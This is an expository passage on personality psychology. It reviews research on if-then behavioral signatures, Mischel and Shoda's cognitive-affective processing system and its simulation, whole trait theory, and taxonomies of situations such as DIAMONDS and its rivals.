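Mischel and Shoda called profiles that are both stable and distinctive *behavioral signatures*, and *Behavioral signatures at the ballpark* (2009) looked for them in youth baseball coaches. Observers unobtrusively recorded each coach's behavior during half-innings when the team was winning, losing, or in a tied or close game. Most coaches had stable and distinctive patterns in how supportive they were and how much they instructed. The study complements the camp study because the coaches were adults who had not come for treatment, and because the score of a game needs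 no interpretation. However, each profile has only three points, and two unrelated three-point profiles will correlate above .5 about a third of the time. The evidence therefore comes from the coaches as a group, as it did with the children, and is weak evidence about any one coach.

The researchers also tested whether these patterns were related to players' attitudes toward the coach. A coach's overall rates of support, punishment and instruction explained little of how much the players liked the coach. Some of the specific patterns did better. Support when winning and punishment when losing were each related to the players' attitudes, but punishment when winning and support when losing were not. It's hard to know how much to make of these mixed results, but the weak result for overall rates suggests that players were responding to more than how often a coach showed each behaviour.

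Marc Fournier, Debbie Moskowitz and David Zuroff (2008) measured how dominant, submissive, agreeable and quarrelsome adults were when dealing with other people. Zuroff and colleagues later reported that the participants' profiles were stable over time, and that differences between people in their average levels accounted for 45 to 53 per cent of the variance, depending on the behaviour. They attribute the rest to the normal effects of situations and to individual profiles. That remainder also includes any error left in the scores, so it is an upper limit on how much the profiles could explain.

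In *Genetic and environmental influences on Person x Situation profiles* (Borkenau, Riemann and colleagues, 2006), 168 pairs of identical twins and 132 pairs of fraternal twins performed 15 tasks, and 120 judges who had never met them rated the performances. Each task had its own eight judges, four for one twin of each pair and four for the other, so no judge rated the same person in two tasks or rated both twins of a pair. A judge who found someone charming in one task therefore could not carry that impression over to ratings of the same person in another task or of the twin.

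Genes accounted for about 25 per cent of the reliable person-by-situation variance, and the environment that twins share, such as their upbringing, for almost none. "Reliable" here refers to agreement among the four judges, which does not show that a twin would behave the same way again. A twin who had a headache during one task, for example, would look subdued to all four. But identical twins are no more likely than fraternal twins to both have a headache, so the genetic share is evidence that part of the profile lasts longer than a day. The remaining three quarters is harder to interpret. It might come from each twin's own history, their state at the time, or both.

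If genes account for 25 per cent of the variation in reliable profiles and the shared environment for none, then under a simple genetic model we would expect a correlation of about .25 between the profiles of identical twins, and about half that between those of fraternal twins. Identical twins would therefore be only slightly alike in the situations where their behaviour rises and falls.

### Questionnaires about many situations

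Asking people how they react in various situations takes much less work than following them around. Norman Endler and his colleagues used this method in the 1960s. In one version, people rated how strongly they would show each of 14 anxiety responses in each of 11 situations. The interactions accounted for considerable variance, and stable differences between people accounted for much less than a simple trait theory would predict. But these studies measured anxiety and hostility, which are emotional states and may vary more from one situation to another than habits do.

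Zuroff and colleagues adapted the method to self-criticism, self-reassurance and self-compassion. They replaced external situations with eight areas of life, including work or study, friendships, physical appearance and money, and gave the questionnaires to four samples of 196 to 274 people aged 18 to 25. Differences between people's average levels accounted for 29 per cent (self-compassion) to 46.5 per cent (self-reassurance) of the variance. Individual profiles accounted for 13.7 per cent (self-compassion) to 26 per cent (self-criticism), and the areas of life themselves had fairly small effects.

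These profiles are substantial, but everyone answered in a single session. Because each area of life had several items, the researchers could separate a person's pattern across areas from the quirks of any one item. They could not tell whether that pattern was lasting or temporary. Someone who had just failed an exam might criticise herself on all six items about academic work and none of those about friendship, and the analysis would count this as part of her profile. Unlike the camp study, this one did not test whether the same profile would return in a month.

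In the sample of 196 university students, the profiles also predicted how students felt in each area of life, beyond what their average level of self-criticism and the area's usual effect predicted. The students reported their self-criticism and their feelings in the same sitting, so a bad week could have affected both.

Other recent studies measure a slope instead of a profile. Niclas Kuper and colleagues (2022) studied individual differences in how closely people's momentary behaviour and feelings follow the characteristics of their situations, for example how much more talkative someone becomes as a situation becomes more sociable. Researchers can calculate a slope from all of a person's reports without first sorting them into a few kinds of situation. But error is still a problem, because a slope calculated from a few dozen reports is imprecise. To check whether it is characteristic of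 the person, researchers calculate it again from different reports.

### Profiles beside average levels

The fairest way to weigh a profile's shape against its elevation is to compare the interaction variance with the person variance, because error in a study affects both shares in the same proportion. In the data of Zuroff and colleagues, elevation accounted for more variance than shape did, and for self-compassion it accounted for about twice as much. The two were closer for self-criticism, where shape accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and elevation for somewhere between 29 and 46.5 per cent.

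The person's share varies widely between studies, even before anyone tries to isolate the interaction. Zuroff and colleagues list earlier estimates for personality traits ranging from .22 for extraversion to .51 for intellect. Two forms of perfectionism, measured in the same study across four areas of life, also differed. The figure was .42 for worrying about falling short in other people's eyes, which perfectionists of this kind seem to do in much of life, and .14 for setting high personal standards, which people evidently tend to do in some areas and not others. There is no single answer to how consistent people are, and probably none to how large profiles are in human behaviour.

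Average levels can matter despite the camp results, and profiles can matter despite the questionnaire results, because a share of variance does not determine which quantity a particular prediction needs. With the invented values used above (P = .15, I = .35, E = .50), perfect knowledge of a child's average level would let us predict a single future score with a correlation of at most √.15, or about .39. Knowing the profile as well would raise the limit to √.50, or about .71. But to approach that limit, we would have to observe the child many times in every kind of situation we wanted to predict, and know which kind was about to occur.

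## The cognitive-affective processing system

An if-then profile describes when a person behaves in a certain way but doesn't explain why. Two boys may both shout whenever an adult warns them, one because he feels humiliated and the other because he has learned that adults give up if he is loud enough. In the 1995 paper that summarised the camp results, Mischel and Shoda also proposed a model of the mental processes that could produce such patterns. They called it the cognitive-affective personality system, and Mischel later used the name cognitive-affective processing system, or CAPS. They wanted one mechanism to explain both the elevation and the shape of people's profiles.

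### From a situation to an action

CAPS is a network of mental units, each more or less active at a given moment. Mischel and Shoda distinguish five kinds. The examples in the table are invented and describe a boy whose glasses another boy has just mocked.

| Kind of unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Categories for oneself, other people and events | "He is making fun of me" |
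| Expectancies and beliefs | What the social world is like, what will follow from an action, what one is able to do | "If I do nothing, the others will join in" |
| Affects | Feelings and bodily reactions | Anger, a hot face |
| Goals and values | Outcomes to seek or avoid, longer projects | Wanting the other boys' respect |
| Competencies and self-regulatory plans | Things one can do, and strategies for managing oneself | Knowing how to joke back, or how to wait until the anger passes |

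Mischel's earlier list, published in 1973, had no separate category for feelings. He and Shoda added one partly because experiments had since shown that people can react emotionally to things such as faces almost at once and without being aware of it.

The model runs from situation to behaviour in four steps, though in a real person they overlap.

1. Features of the situation activate some encodings and feelings.
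2. Active units excite some of the units they are connected to and inhibit others.
3. The activation reaches plans and scripts for action, and the person does something.
4. The action changes the situation that the person meets next.

Mischel and Shoda give the example of someone waiting for medical test results. She picks out certain features of the situation and encodes them as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, so she looks for further signs of danger, which strengthen her sense of threat. The threat also activates a belief that she can't control what happens, which makes her more anxious and leads her to expect bad news. The anxiety and the expectation then activate defensive plans. Another patient might see the same threat but connect it to a belief that early treatment works, and ring the clinic.

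People differ in how easily each unit becomes active. One woman may think of herself as a mother in almost any setting, and another only at home. Many theories of the time already included such differences. Mischel and Shoda added that people also differ in how their units are connected, and they considered these connections the core of personality. The connections are functional, so saying that a belief excites a feeling means that the feeling tends to become active when the belief does, and implies nothing about particular brain cells.

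The system's structure is its units and the connections among them, and its state is the pattern of activity at one moment. The structure stays much the same unless the person learns something new, develops or undergoes a biochemical change. The state changes whenever the active features of the situation change. It is never exactly the same twice, even when someone meets the same colleague in the same office, so behaviour would be partly unpredictable even to an observer who knew every outward feature of the situation.

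Because of step 4, people can help create the situations they react to. If two people spend a lot of time together, each person's behaviour is a large part of the other's situation. Mischel reports that when computer simulations joined two such systems in this way, the pair developed patterns that were not a simple average of the two personalities.

### Rejection sensitivity

CAPS is very abstract, so researchers have had to specify its units for particular kinds of people. In *Applying the Cognitive-Affective Processing Systems Approach to Conceptualizing Rejection Sensitivity*, Ayduk and Gyurak (2008) present the research on rejection sensitivity as a sustained attempt to do this. Rejection-sensitive people anxiously expect others to reject them, readily perceive rejection and overreact to it.

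Downey and Feldman (1996), in *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, measured the anxious expectation of rejection separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Their questionnaire describes 18 requests, such as asking a friend for a big favour. For each one, people rate from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to agree. The item score is the anxiety rating multiplied by the expectation of rejection, which is 7 minus the likelihood rating. Someone who rates anxiety 5 and likelihood 2 scores 5 × 5 = 25, while someone equally anxious but sure of a yes (a rating of 6) scores 5 × 1 = 5. The overall score is the average of the 18 items, and its mean among 584 students was 9.66. Scores correlated at .78 with scores four months later.

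This measure of an if-then disposition averages over situations, as a trait score would. But all 18 situations share one psychological feature, the possibility of being refused by someone who is, or might become, important to the person.

Downey and Feldman then tested whether high scorers see rejection where others don't. Each of 47 students had a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex, who was working for the experimenters, and expected a second one. The experimenter told some students that the stranger did not want to continue, without giving a reason, and told the others that there wasn't enough time. Students who were told that the stranger did not want to continue felt more rejected than before, and the increase was larger the higher their questionnaire score. Those who were told there wasn't enough time felt slightly less rejected, whatever their score.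 Anxiety, anger and depression showed no such pattern.

So the reaction depended on a particular feature of the situation, as CAPS requires. The sample was small, and the experiment covers only the step from an ambiguous event to a feeling of rejection. The experimenter did not rate any participants as angry. The evidence for the later steps comes from studies of couples. Downey and Feldman found that the partners of rejection-sensitive people were less satisfied with the relationship, and that jealousy in rejection-sensitive men, and hostility and reduced support in rejection-sensitive women, helped to explain why.

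Mischel and Shoda suggest that rejection-sensitive people may also be unusually tender. A rejection-sensitive man might be more romantic and attentive than most men with a potential partner who isn't yet committed to him, or when his partner is about to leave. But he might be coercive when a committed partner pays attention to somebody else. If we described him with a list of adjectives, we would have to call him both caring and cruel, which looks like a contradiction. In CAPS, the goal of avoiding rejection could activate a script for courtship when he is still trying to win someone over, and a script for control when he thinks he has been betrayed.

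The evidence for the hostile behaviour in this profile is much better than the evidence for the tender behaviour. Mischel and Shoda write only that the profile "may include" both, and they leave open whether the two serve the same goal. They cite an unpublished manuscript on male violence and an earlier book on battered women, whereas Downey and Feldman's main findings concern hostility, jealousy and a lack of support. Mischel later wrote that rejection-sensitive people may be no more hostile overall than others, in which case a measure of average hostility would not distinguish them.

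This example also shows how behaviour affects the next situation. A man who tries to control his partner because he fears that she will leave gives her a reason to leave, and if she does, she confirms his expectation. But Mischel reports that highly rejection-sensitive people who also regulated themselves well did not develop the expected problems. In the model's terms, they had the same expectation of rejection as other highly rejection-sensitive people, but different competencies connected to it.

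### A hundred simulated people

Mischel and Shoda used a computer simulation to test whether a system of this kind would produce stable profiles. Each of the 100 simulated people had four mediating units, which stood for thoughts and feelings in general, and a fifth unit for a behaviour that they labelled "friendly". The simulated world had six features, and each situation combined two of them, giving 15 possible situations.

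Every feature had a weight for every mediating unit, positive if it excited the unit and negative if it inhibited it. Every mediating unit had a weight for the behaviour. The program drew all these weights at random for each person, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of .5, and then kept them fixed. If xᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature i to unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from unit j to the behaviour, then

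aⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ > 0, and otherwise 0

behaviour = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + noise

A mediating unit is on if its inputs add up to more than zero and off otherwise. The noise was a new random number on each occasion, with a standard deviation of .3.

Mischel and Shoda published all the weights for one simulated person, Person 1. If we leave out the noise, we can use them to calculate his behaviour in a situation with features 3 and 4 and in another with features 5 and 6.

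| Mediating unit | Features 3 and 4 | Features 5 and 6 | Weight to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .31 − .05 = .26, on | −.42 + .03 = −.39, off | .20 |
| 2 | −.38 − .10 = −.48, off | 1.28 + .29 = 1.57, on | −.56 |
| 3 | .20 + .77 = .97, on | .10 − .12 = −.02, off | 1.07 |
| 4 | .21 + 1.19 = 1.40, on | −.15 + 1.06 = .91, on | .55 |

When a situation has features 3 and 4, units 1, 3 and 4 are on, and the behaviour is .20 + 1.07 + .55 = 1.82. When it has features 5 and 6, units 2 and 4 are on, and the behaviour is −.56 + .55 = −.01. Person 1 is very friendly in the first situation and neutral in the second, although his weights are the same in both.

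Unit 3 barely stays off in the second situation. If its weight from feature 5 were .13 instead of .10, its inputs would sum to .01 and it would switch on, changing his behaviour from −.01 to 1.06. Two people with almost identical networks can therefore behave quite differently in the same situation.

The program put each simulated person through the 15 situations twice, and Mischel and Shoda correlated each person's two profiles to measure their stability. The average stability was .66, and 90 of the 100 people had a stability above .20. Person 1's was .83, which we can reproduce from his weights with the formula I / (I + E) from the previous section. His noise-free behaviour has a variance of about .43 across the 15 situations and the noise has a variance of .3², or .09, so the expected stability is .43/.52, or .83.

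Mischel and Shoda point out that the size of these figures depends on how much noise they added, so the .66 is no evidence about real people. Another of their simulated people, Person 5, had a stability of only .13, though his network was as fixed as everyone else's. Presumably his network produced much the same behaviour in every situation, so the noise hid the small differences between situations. A real child with an unstable profile might likewise have a stable personality.

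The simulation also left out much of the theory. The four mediating units did not excite or inhibit one another, and behaviour did not change the next situation. The result shows that even a very simple system with fixed connections can produce stable profiles, but the simulation did not test the dynamics that Mischel and Shoda describe.

### Average levels without a general trait

The simulated people also differed in how friendly they were on average, though no unit stood for general friendliness. The reason is that a person's average depends on how often each mediating unit is on and on its weight to the behaviour. Over the 15 situations, Person 1's units 1 to 4 are on 4, 7, 9 and 14 times. His average, again without noise, is

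(4 × .20 − 7 × .56 + 9 × 1.07 + 14 × .55) / 15 = 14.21 / 15 ≈ .95

The weights were drawn around zero, so the average for the simulated population should be close to zero. Person 1 is well above that average, and someone whose most active units had negative weights would be well below it.

This refutes one argument for general traits, which is that if people differ reliably in their average behaviour, something inside them must correspond to that average. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* compares this mistake to concluding from brisk weather that the climate contains a disposition of briskness.

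But Mischel and Shoda left general traits out of their program, so their absence is an assumption, not a result. If each simulated person also had a constant that made him a little more or less friendly in every situation, the averages would differ for that reason too, and nobody could tell from the averages alone whether a person had such a constant. Changing the mixture of situations would help. Person 1 averages 1.44 over the five situations that contain feature 4, and only .52 over the five that contain feature 5. A constant would add the same amount to both averages, so it could not produce the difference between them. Real people could easily have both a network and a general tendency, such as a low threshold for anger, and the simulation gives no reason to think otherwise.

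The simulation also produced people who were more consistent than real ones. Mischel and Shoda report only that consistency across situations was positive, but we can estimate it from their design. A mediating unit is on half the time and its weight to the behaviour has a variance of .25, so with four units the variance of behaviour across people in one situation is 4 × .5 × .25 = .50, plus .09 for noise, which gives .59. The covariance between two situations is 4 × .25 times the probability that a given unit is on in both. That probability is 1/4 if the situations share no feature and 1/3 if they share one. Each situation shares a feature with eight of the others and none with six, so the average covariance is about .30 and the average consistency is .30/.59, or about .50, compared with an average of .14 for Newcomb's boys.

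If a mediating unit in the program sent −1 instead of 0 when it was off, consistency would fall to about .17 by the same calculation, and profile stability would rise to about .90. Nothing in the theory favours 0 over −1, so the theory is compatible with people being fairly consistent or hardly consistent at all.

### Many networks behind one profile

A more general problem for CAPS is that a profile doesn't identify the network that produced it. Each simulated person has 28 weights, 24 from features to mediating units and 4 from those units to the behaviour, and an observer would have to infer them from a profile of only 15 points. If Person 1's weight from feature 4 to unit 4 were 5 instead of 1.19, his 15 behaviours would be the same, because unit 4 is already on whenever feature 4 is present. Observing more situations would rule out some networks but would not solve the problem, because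 some changes, such as doubling all the weights into a unit, never affect whether the unit is on. The numbers would also be the same whether unit 3 stood for "she likes me" or "I need something from her", which is the difference we most want to know about.

A network of this kind can reproduce any profile if we can add as many units as we like. A unit with weights of 1 from features 3 and 4 and −2 from the other four features will be on only when features 3 and 4 occur together. With fifteen such units, one for each situation, we could set the behaviour in every situation separately. CAPS therefore excludes no particular stable profile. It does lead us to expect that people will have stable profiles of some shape, which the strict notion of a trait did not, and the observations at the camp support this. But any theory in which people react in lasting and different ways to situations would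 lead us to expect the same, including one in which they have learned a separate habit for each situation.

Mischel calls CAPS a "meta-theory", a framework for building more specific theories, so it can reasonably leave the details open. He proposes to address the problem of the hidden network by measuring the network separately. Researchers could use priming, in which they show people a word or picture and see which ideas become more active, or the Implicit Association Test, which infers how strongly people associate two ideas from how quickly they sort them together. They could then use these measurements to simulate one person's network and predict part of that person's profile before observing it. Mischel presented this in 2004 as future research.

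The reply is right in principle, and some research already follows it on a smaller scale. In one study, Downey and Feldman measured students' anxious expectations before they began a new relationship. Students with stronger expectations were later more inclined to see their new partner's insensitive behaviour as deliberate rejection. The prediction could have failed, since neither the partner nor the relationship could have influenced the first measurement. Experimenters can also change a unit directly. Mischel and Shoda describe 4-year-olds who had to wait for pretzels. Children prompted to think about the crunchy, salty taste found it very hard to wait, while those who thought of the pretzels as little logs found it easy. The pretzels were the same, so the difference must have come from how the children encoded them.

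These studies support particular links between units in groups of people. Much of the writing on CAPS concerns individuals, but identifying one person's whole network would take far more measurements. If a man is tender in March and violent in June, we can nearly always draw a network that fits his behaviour afterwards. That network explains his behaviour only if we had measured some of its parts beforehand.

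### Whole trait theory

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, combine processes like these with the broad traits that Mischel had criticised. They start from the Big Five, the traits that personality psychologists use most: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. In their view, each whole trait is made up of two separate parts, one descriptive and one explanatory. The descriptive part is the density distribution from Fleeson's earlier work, which shows how often a person acts at each level of the trait. The explanatory part is the set of social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those actions.

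Much of this agrees with CAPS. Fleeson and Jayawickreme also want to explain why people react differently to situations, and they propose the same general kind of mechanisms as Mischel and Shoda. The main difference is what the mechanisms have to explain. Mischel and Shoda start with a person's pattern across situations and treat the average as one of its results, whereas Fleeson and Jayawickreme start with five dimensions that describe everyone and look for the mechanisms behind each.

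This makes people easier to compare, but a distribution contains less information than a profile. If we shuffled Person 1's 15 behaviours among the 15 situations, his distribution would stay the same, though he would be friendly in different places and towards different people. The descriptive part of whole trait theory can't distinguish these two profiles, so the explanatory part has to.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme ask researchers to identify the mechanisms behind the Big Five, so this half of the theory is partly a research programme. The descriptive half has more support. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* reports wide support for the claim that people's scores on Big Five questionnaires align closely with the averages of their momentary reports, although researchers still debate what those averages capture. Whole trait theory also has the hidden-network problem,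 because many different mechanisms could produce the same distribution, so researchers would again have to measure the mechanisms independently.

One can accept processes like those in CAPS without giving up broad traits. The simulated people differ in their average friendliness. Fleeson and Jayawickreme would describe these differences as part of a trait, while Mischel and Shoda would describe them as one expression of a stable system.

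## Taxonomies of situations: DIAMONDS and its rivals

CAPS explains behaviour by the features of situations, but Mischel and Shoda supplied no general list of features. The researchers at Wediko identified theirs by interviewing people at that one summer camp. Someone studying nurses would have to identify new features, and could not easily compare the nurses' profiles with the children's, because some camp situations, such as being given time out, do not occur on a hospital ward. A taxonomy of situations avoids this problem by giving researchers a fixed set of dimensions for describing any situation.

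Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) argued that the lack of a taxonomy of situations was impeding personality research, which already had a fairly well-agreed taxonomy of traits. A fixed taxonomy also commits researchers to a set of dimensions before they observe any behaviour, so they can't search afterwards for whichever features happen to make that behaviour look orderly.

### From 89 statements to eight dimensions

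DIAMONDS, one of the most widely used taxonomies, grew out of the Riverside Situational Q-sort, a set of statements about situations that Seth Wagerman and David Funder developed at the University of California, Riverside. Sherman's *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (2011) used a version with 81 statements. *Riverside Situational Q-sort Version 2.0* includes statements that somebody is trying to impress someone, that minor details might be important, and that somebody is insulting the person.

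A rater sorts the statements into nine piles, from extremely uncharacteristic of the situation to extremely characteristic. Each pile must hold a set number, from three at either end to fifteen in the middle, so the rater has to decide which few features matter most. The piles show the order of the features but not their strength, so a slightly tense dinner and a disastrous one could produce the same piles.

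Wagerman and Funder based the statements on the California Adult Q-sort, an older set of 100 descriptions of personality. For each description, they wrote a statement about a situation that might bring out that characteristic. The description of a talkative person, for example, led to a statement that talking is allowed or expected. This gave their Q-sort wide coverage, but it also made it almost inevitable that dimensions of situations would somewhat resemble personality traits.

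In 2014, Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues reduced a later version with 89 statements to eight dimensions in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS*. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, if situations where a job needs doing also tend to be situations where others are counting on the person, a single dimension can summarise both statements. The researchers then tested how far raters agreed on the dimensions, and whether the dimensions were related to physical cues and to behaviour.

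The name DIAMONDS is made from the first letter of each of the eight dimensions, except "positivity", which contributes its second letter. The last column of the table shows how one candidate might rate a job interview, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). These scores are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | What it describes | Example | Job interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Tasks or work to do | Filling in a tax return | 6.0 |
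| Intellect | Deep thinking, or a chance to show one's intellect | A philosophy seminar | 6.0 |
| Adversity | Threats, criticism or blame | A manager blaming someone for a lost order | 2.0 |
| Mating | Love, sex or potential partners | A first date | 1.3 |
| pOsitivity | Pleasure and play | A birthday picnic | 3.0 |
| Negativity | Possible stress, tension or frustration | Sitting on a delayed train before an appointment | 6.3 |
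| Deception | Possible lying, mistrust or betrayal | Buying a used car from a stranger | 4.0 |
| Sociality | Communication and relationships | Catching up with an old friend | 5.0 |

Adversity and Negativity are easy to confuse. Adversity concerns what other people or things are doing to the person, and Negativity concerns the unpleasant feelings the situation could produce. A friendly interviewer doesn't threaten or blame anyone, but the interview may still be very stressful.

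The scores come from the S8*, a questionnaire with three items for each dimension. The Duty items are that a job needs to be done, that the situation requires task-oriented thinking, and that the person has duties to fulfil. If the candidate answers 5, 7 and 6, the Duty score is the average of the three, 6.0. For Adversity, she might answer 3 for being criticised, 1 for being blamed and 2 for being threatened, which gives 2.0.

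*Measuring the Situational Eight DIAMONDS Characteristics of Situations* describes the S8* as a shorter version of the RSQ-8, a 32-item questionnaire. In Rauthmann and Sherman (2017), the internal consistency of the S8* scales (Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the items in a scale correlate) ranges from .61 to .90. The two questionnaires also had almost identical patterns of correlation with other measures.

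In *Using the situational characteristics of the DIAMONDS taxonomy to distinguish sports*, Terwiel, Rauthmann and Luhmann (2020) surveyed 7,835 athletes, who rated 138 sports on a slightly adapted S8*. Alpha was .81 for Intellect but only .59 for Mating and .60 for Adversity. Chess scored highest for Intellect and partner dancing for Mating, which is reassuring. But bodybuilding came second for Mating, presumably because one of the three items asks whether physical attractiveness is relevant. Capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, scored highest for Deception, though feinting at an opponent has little in common with betraying a friend.

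### Similar situations and similar behaviour

If the Riverside statements describe what people respond to, a person should behave more similarly in two situations when their descriptions are more similar. Sherman, Christopher Nave and David Funder tested this in the study of 202 students mentioned earlier. On each of four visits, students wrote on a card what they had been doing at a set time the day before, such as 2 p.m. They then sorted the 81 statements to describe the situation, and 67 statements about behaviour to describe how they had acted.

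The researchers measured consistency by correlating a student's 67 behaviour scores in one situation with the same student's scores in another. They measured the similarity of the situations in the same way, using the 81 situation scores. Four situations give six pairs, so each student had six correlations of each kind. For comparison, they also correlated every description with every other, regardless of who had provided it. Research assistants read the cards and gave a second description of each situation.

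| What they correlated | Average within one student | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, as the student described it | .41 | .23 |
| Situations, as the student described them | .33 | .20 |
| Situations, as the assistants described them | .52 | .45 |

The students were therefore somewhat consistent, and each student's situations were more like one another than like other students' situations. People who spend most afternoons in the library will behave similarly on most afternoons partly because their situations are similar.

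Students whose situations were more similar on average also behaved more consistently. The correlation was .66 (95 per cent confidence interval .58 to .74) when the students described the situations and .33 when the assistants did. The researchers also looked at the six pairs of situations within each student. About 87 per cent of students behaved more similarly in more similar situations, and the average correlation was .63. Personality still mattered when the researchers controlled for similarity. More neurotic students were less consistent, with a correlation of −.20.

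This strongly supports the Riverside statements as descriptions of what behaviour depends on, but it gives weaker support to Mischel and Shoda's claim about individuals, because the debate over traits concerns rank-order consistency, which is a different kind. Suppose every student is quiet in lectures and loud at parties, and the students don't otherwise differ. A student who reported four lectures would look very consistent, and one who reported two lectures and two parties would look less so. Similarity would predict consistency even though nobody had a distinctive pattern of behaviour. The finding from the camp study, that consistency rose with the number of shared features, does not have this weakness because it concerned rank order.

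Self-report is another difficulty. A student in a bad mood during one visit might have described both the situation and his own behaviour in gloomy terms. The same problem affects much of the evidence that DIAMONDS predicts behaviour. Terwiel and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which participants reported on their daily lives as they happened, and both personality and the DIAMONDS dimensions helped to explain how they felt and acted. But the participants rated their own situations, so their ratings reflected their state of mind as well as what was happening around them.

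A workplace study, *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior*, found that people whose personality was more consistent from one survey to the next were also more consistent in organizational citizenship behaviour, such as helping colleagues. How consistent their situations seemed to them partly accounted for this relationship. The employees reported their own personality, situations and behaviour in the same surveys, so we cannot tell from this study whether the situations were consistent or only seemed so.

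### What the person sees and what others see

People's ratings of their own situation reflect both what was happening and how they saw it, and we can't separate the two from those ratings alone. We also need ratings from someone else, such as a bystander or someone who reads a description afterwards. This puts Murray's distinction between alpha and beta press into practice.

In Sherman's study, four research assistants read each card and sorted the 81 statements. Two assistants' sorts of the same situation correlated at .49 on average, compared with about .23 for sorts of randomly paired situations. Averaging four assistants' sorts raises the reliability to about .79 by the Spearman-Brown formula, matching the figure Sherman reports. The researchers replaced about 50 sorts that agreed too little with the others, so agreement among unselected readers would be slightly lower.

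An agreement of .49 is respectable, considering that some cards contained little more than "I was watching TV". It also means that one outsider's description is a poor substitute for the average of several. In the survey of athletes, Terwiel and colleagues measured agreement on each item from 0 (total disagreement) to 1 (total agreement), and the averages for the 24 items ranged from .47 to .60. They also excluded sports for which the reliability of the average rating was below .75, but that threshold is easy to exceed with many raters. With 57 raters, about the average number per sport, the reliability is .75 even if two individual raters correlate at only .05.

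Once we have outsiders' ratings, we can predict a person's own rating from them:

own rating = a + b × (outsiders' average rating) + remainder

The researcher estimates the constants a and b from everyone's data. Suppose outsiders' ratings of a party lead us to expect a guest to place "the situation is potentially threatening" in pile 3 of 9, but she places it in pile 7. The remainder, 4, is an estimate of how much more threatening the party seemed to her than we expected.

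Sherman found that these remainders were related to personality. Students with higher well-being saw their situations as more positive than the assistants' ratings suggested. Extraverted students were more likely than introverted ones to think they were the centre of attention, and narcissistic students saw more opportunities to show off and control other people.

The remainder reflects facts that the outsiders didn't know, as well as interpretation. An extraverted student may really have been the centre of attention at lunch, but no assistant could learn that from the words "eating lunch with 2 friends on campus" on a card. Error in either rating also affects the remainder. Ratings from the two friends would help, since they were there and could see who was doing the talking.

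The same uncertainty affects one of the study's most interesting results. On its own, the assistants' measure of similarity predicted consistency at .33, but its contribution fell to .06 when the researchers added the students' measure to the equation. Sherman suggests that the objective features of a situation affect people through how they perceive them, which is surely true to some extent. But the students also knew much more about their situations than the assistants did, and they described their behaviour in the same sitting. Either fact could make the students' measure a better predictor even if perception played no special role.

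### Six rivals

Six other taxonomies appeared between 2015 and 2020. The main difference between them is where their creators looked for dimensions.

Three of the rival taxonomies began with adjectives, on the assumption that a language has words for the differences between situations that its speakers care about. CAPTION (Complexity, Adversity, Positive valence, Typicality, Importance, humOr and Negative valence) started from English adjectives in film subtitles, Situation Five from German adjectives and Situation Six from Hebrew ones. This method can add dimensions that have no counterpart among the eight DIAMONDS, such as Typicality, which is how ordinary a situation feels.

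Two other taxonomies began with theories. The Situational Affordances for Adaptive Problems draws on evolutionary theory and classifies situations by the recurring problems they pose, such as avoiding disease, gaining status, keeping a mate or caring for relatives. The Situational Interdependence Scale draws on interdependence theory, which is about how people's outcomes depend on one another's choices. It covers, for example, whether the people in a situation have conflicting interests and who has more power.

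Griffo and Colvin (2019), in *An Exploration of Subjective Situation Dimensions Associated With Situation-Specific Behavior*, began with situations that participants listed freely. They found five dimensions: positive feelings and affiliation, negative feelings, achievement, dominance or aggression, and the strength of the situation. They also had participants rate laboratory situations where behaviour could be measured objectively, which is a useful check on self-report.

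Together with DIAMONDS, these taxonomies have 43 dimensions, many of which overlap. Rauthmann and Kai Horstmann grouped them into six domains in 2019:

- threat from other people or things
- stress
- tasks
- processing, meaning intellectual work
- fun
- mundaneness.

Of the DIAMONDS dimensions, Adversity and Deception belong mainly under threat, Negativity under stress, Duty under tasks, Intellect under processing and pOsitivity under fun. Mating and Sociality are harder to place. The grouping relied partly on correlations between pairs of taxonomies and partly on what the dimensions mean. *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* (2024) notes that nobody had analysed all 43 dimensions together in one dataset.

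The first five domains also resemble the Big Five personality traits. For example, tasks correspond to conscientiousness and stress to low emotional stability. This resemblance is unsurprising for DIAMONDS, given where the Riverside statements came from, but it is more interesting in taxonomies that began with adjectives. Perhaps people judge a situation largely by the people in it, so a party with cheerful guests counts as a cheerful situation.

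*Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* reports a Korean study in which 363 employed, university-educated adults aged 25 to 39 recalled what they had been doing at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. or 7 p.m. the day before and rated that situation on both questionnaires. A factor analysis of the 15 dimensions from both taxonomies gave seven domains: negativity, tasks, positivity, threats, resolution (important and complex matters), sociality and typicality. An earlier study of Western participants had also found seven.

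This agreement is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose seven domains partly because the earlier study had, and some of the dimensions ended up in different domains. Only three factors explained more variance than one of the 15 original dimensions would. Sociality and typicality each consisted of one original dimension, so combining the taxonomies had not simplified them. The threats domain was an odd mixture of Mating and Adversity, which the researchers thought might reflect criticism from a partner or unwanted sexual situations. Each participant also rated only one situation, so the analysis could not distinguish people who tend to see situations negatively from people who had been in a negative situation.

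The researchers also examined solutions with fewer domains. The three-domain solution (negativity, positivity and tasks) matched earlier research much better, and they recommend it to anyone who wants a simple structure that holds across cultures. People in several countries probably distinguish good situations from bad ones, and situations with work to do from those without. The evidence for any particular list of six, seven or eight dimensions is much weaker.

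### General dimensions and particular people

All these taxonomies summarise how people in general describe situations, and most of them concern everyday life. They don't identify which features are active for a given person. The factor analysis that produced DIAMONDS grouped statements by how their ratings varied together across situations, without using data on behaviour. A feature that is rare, or unrelated to other features, will not form its own dimension, however strongly some people react to it.

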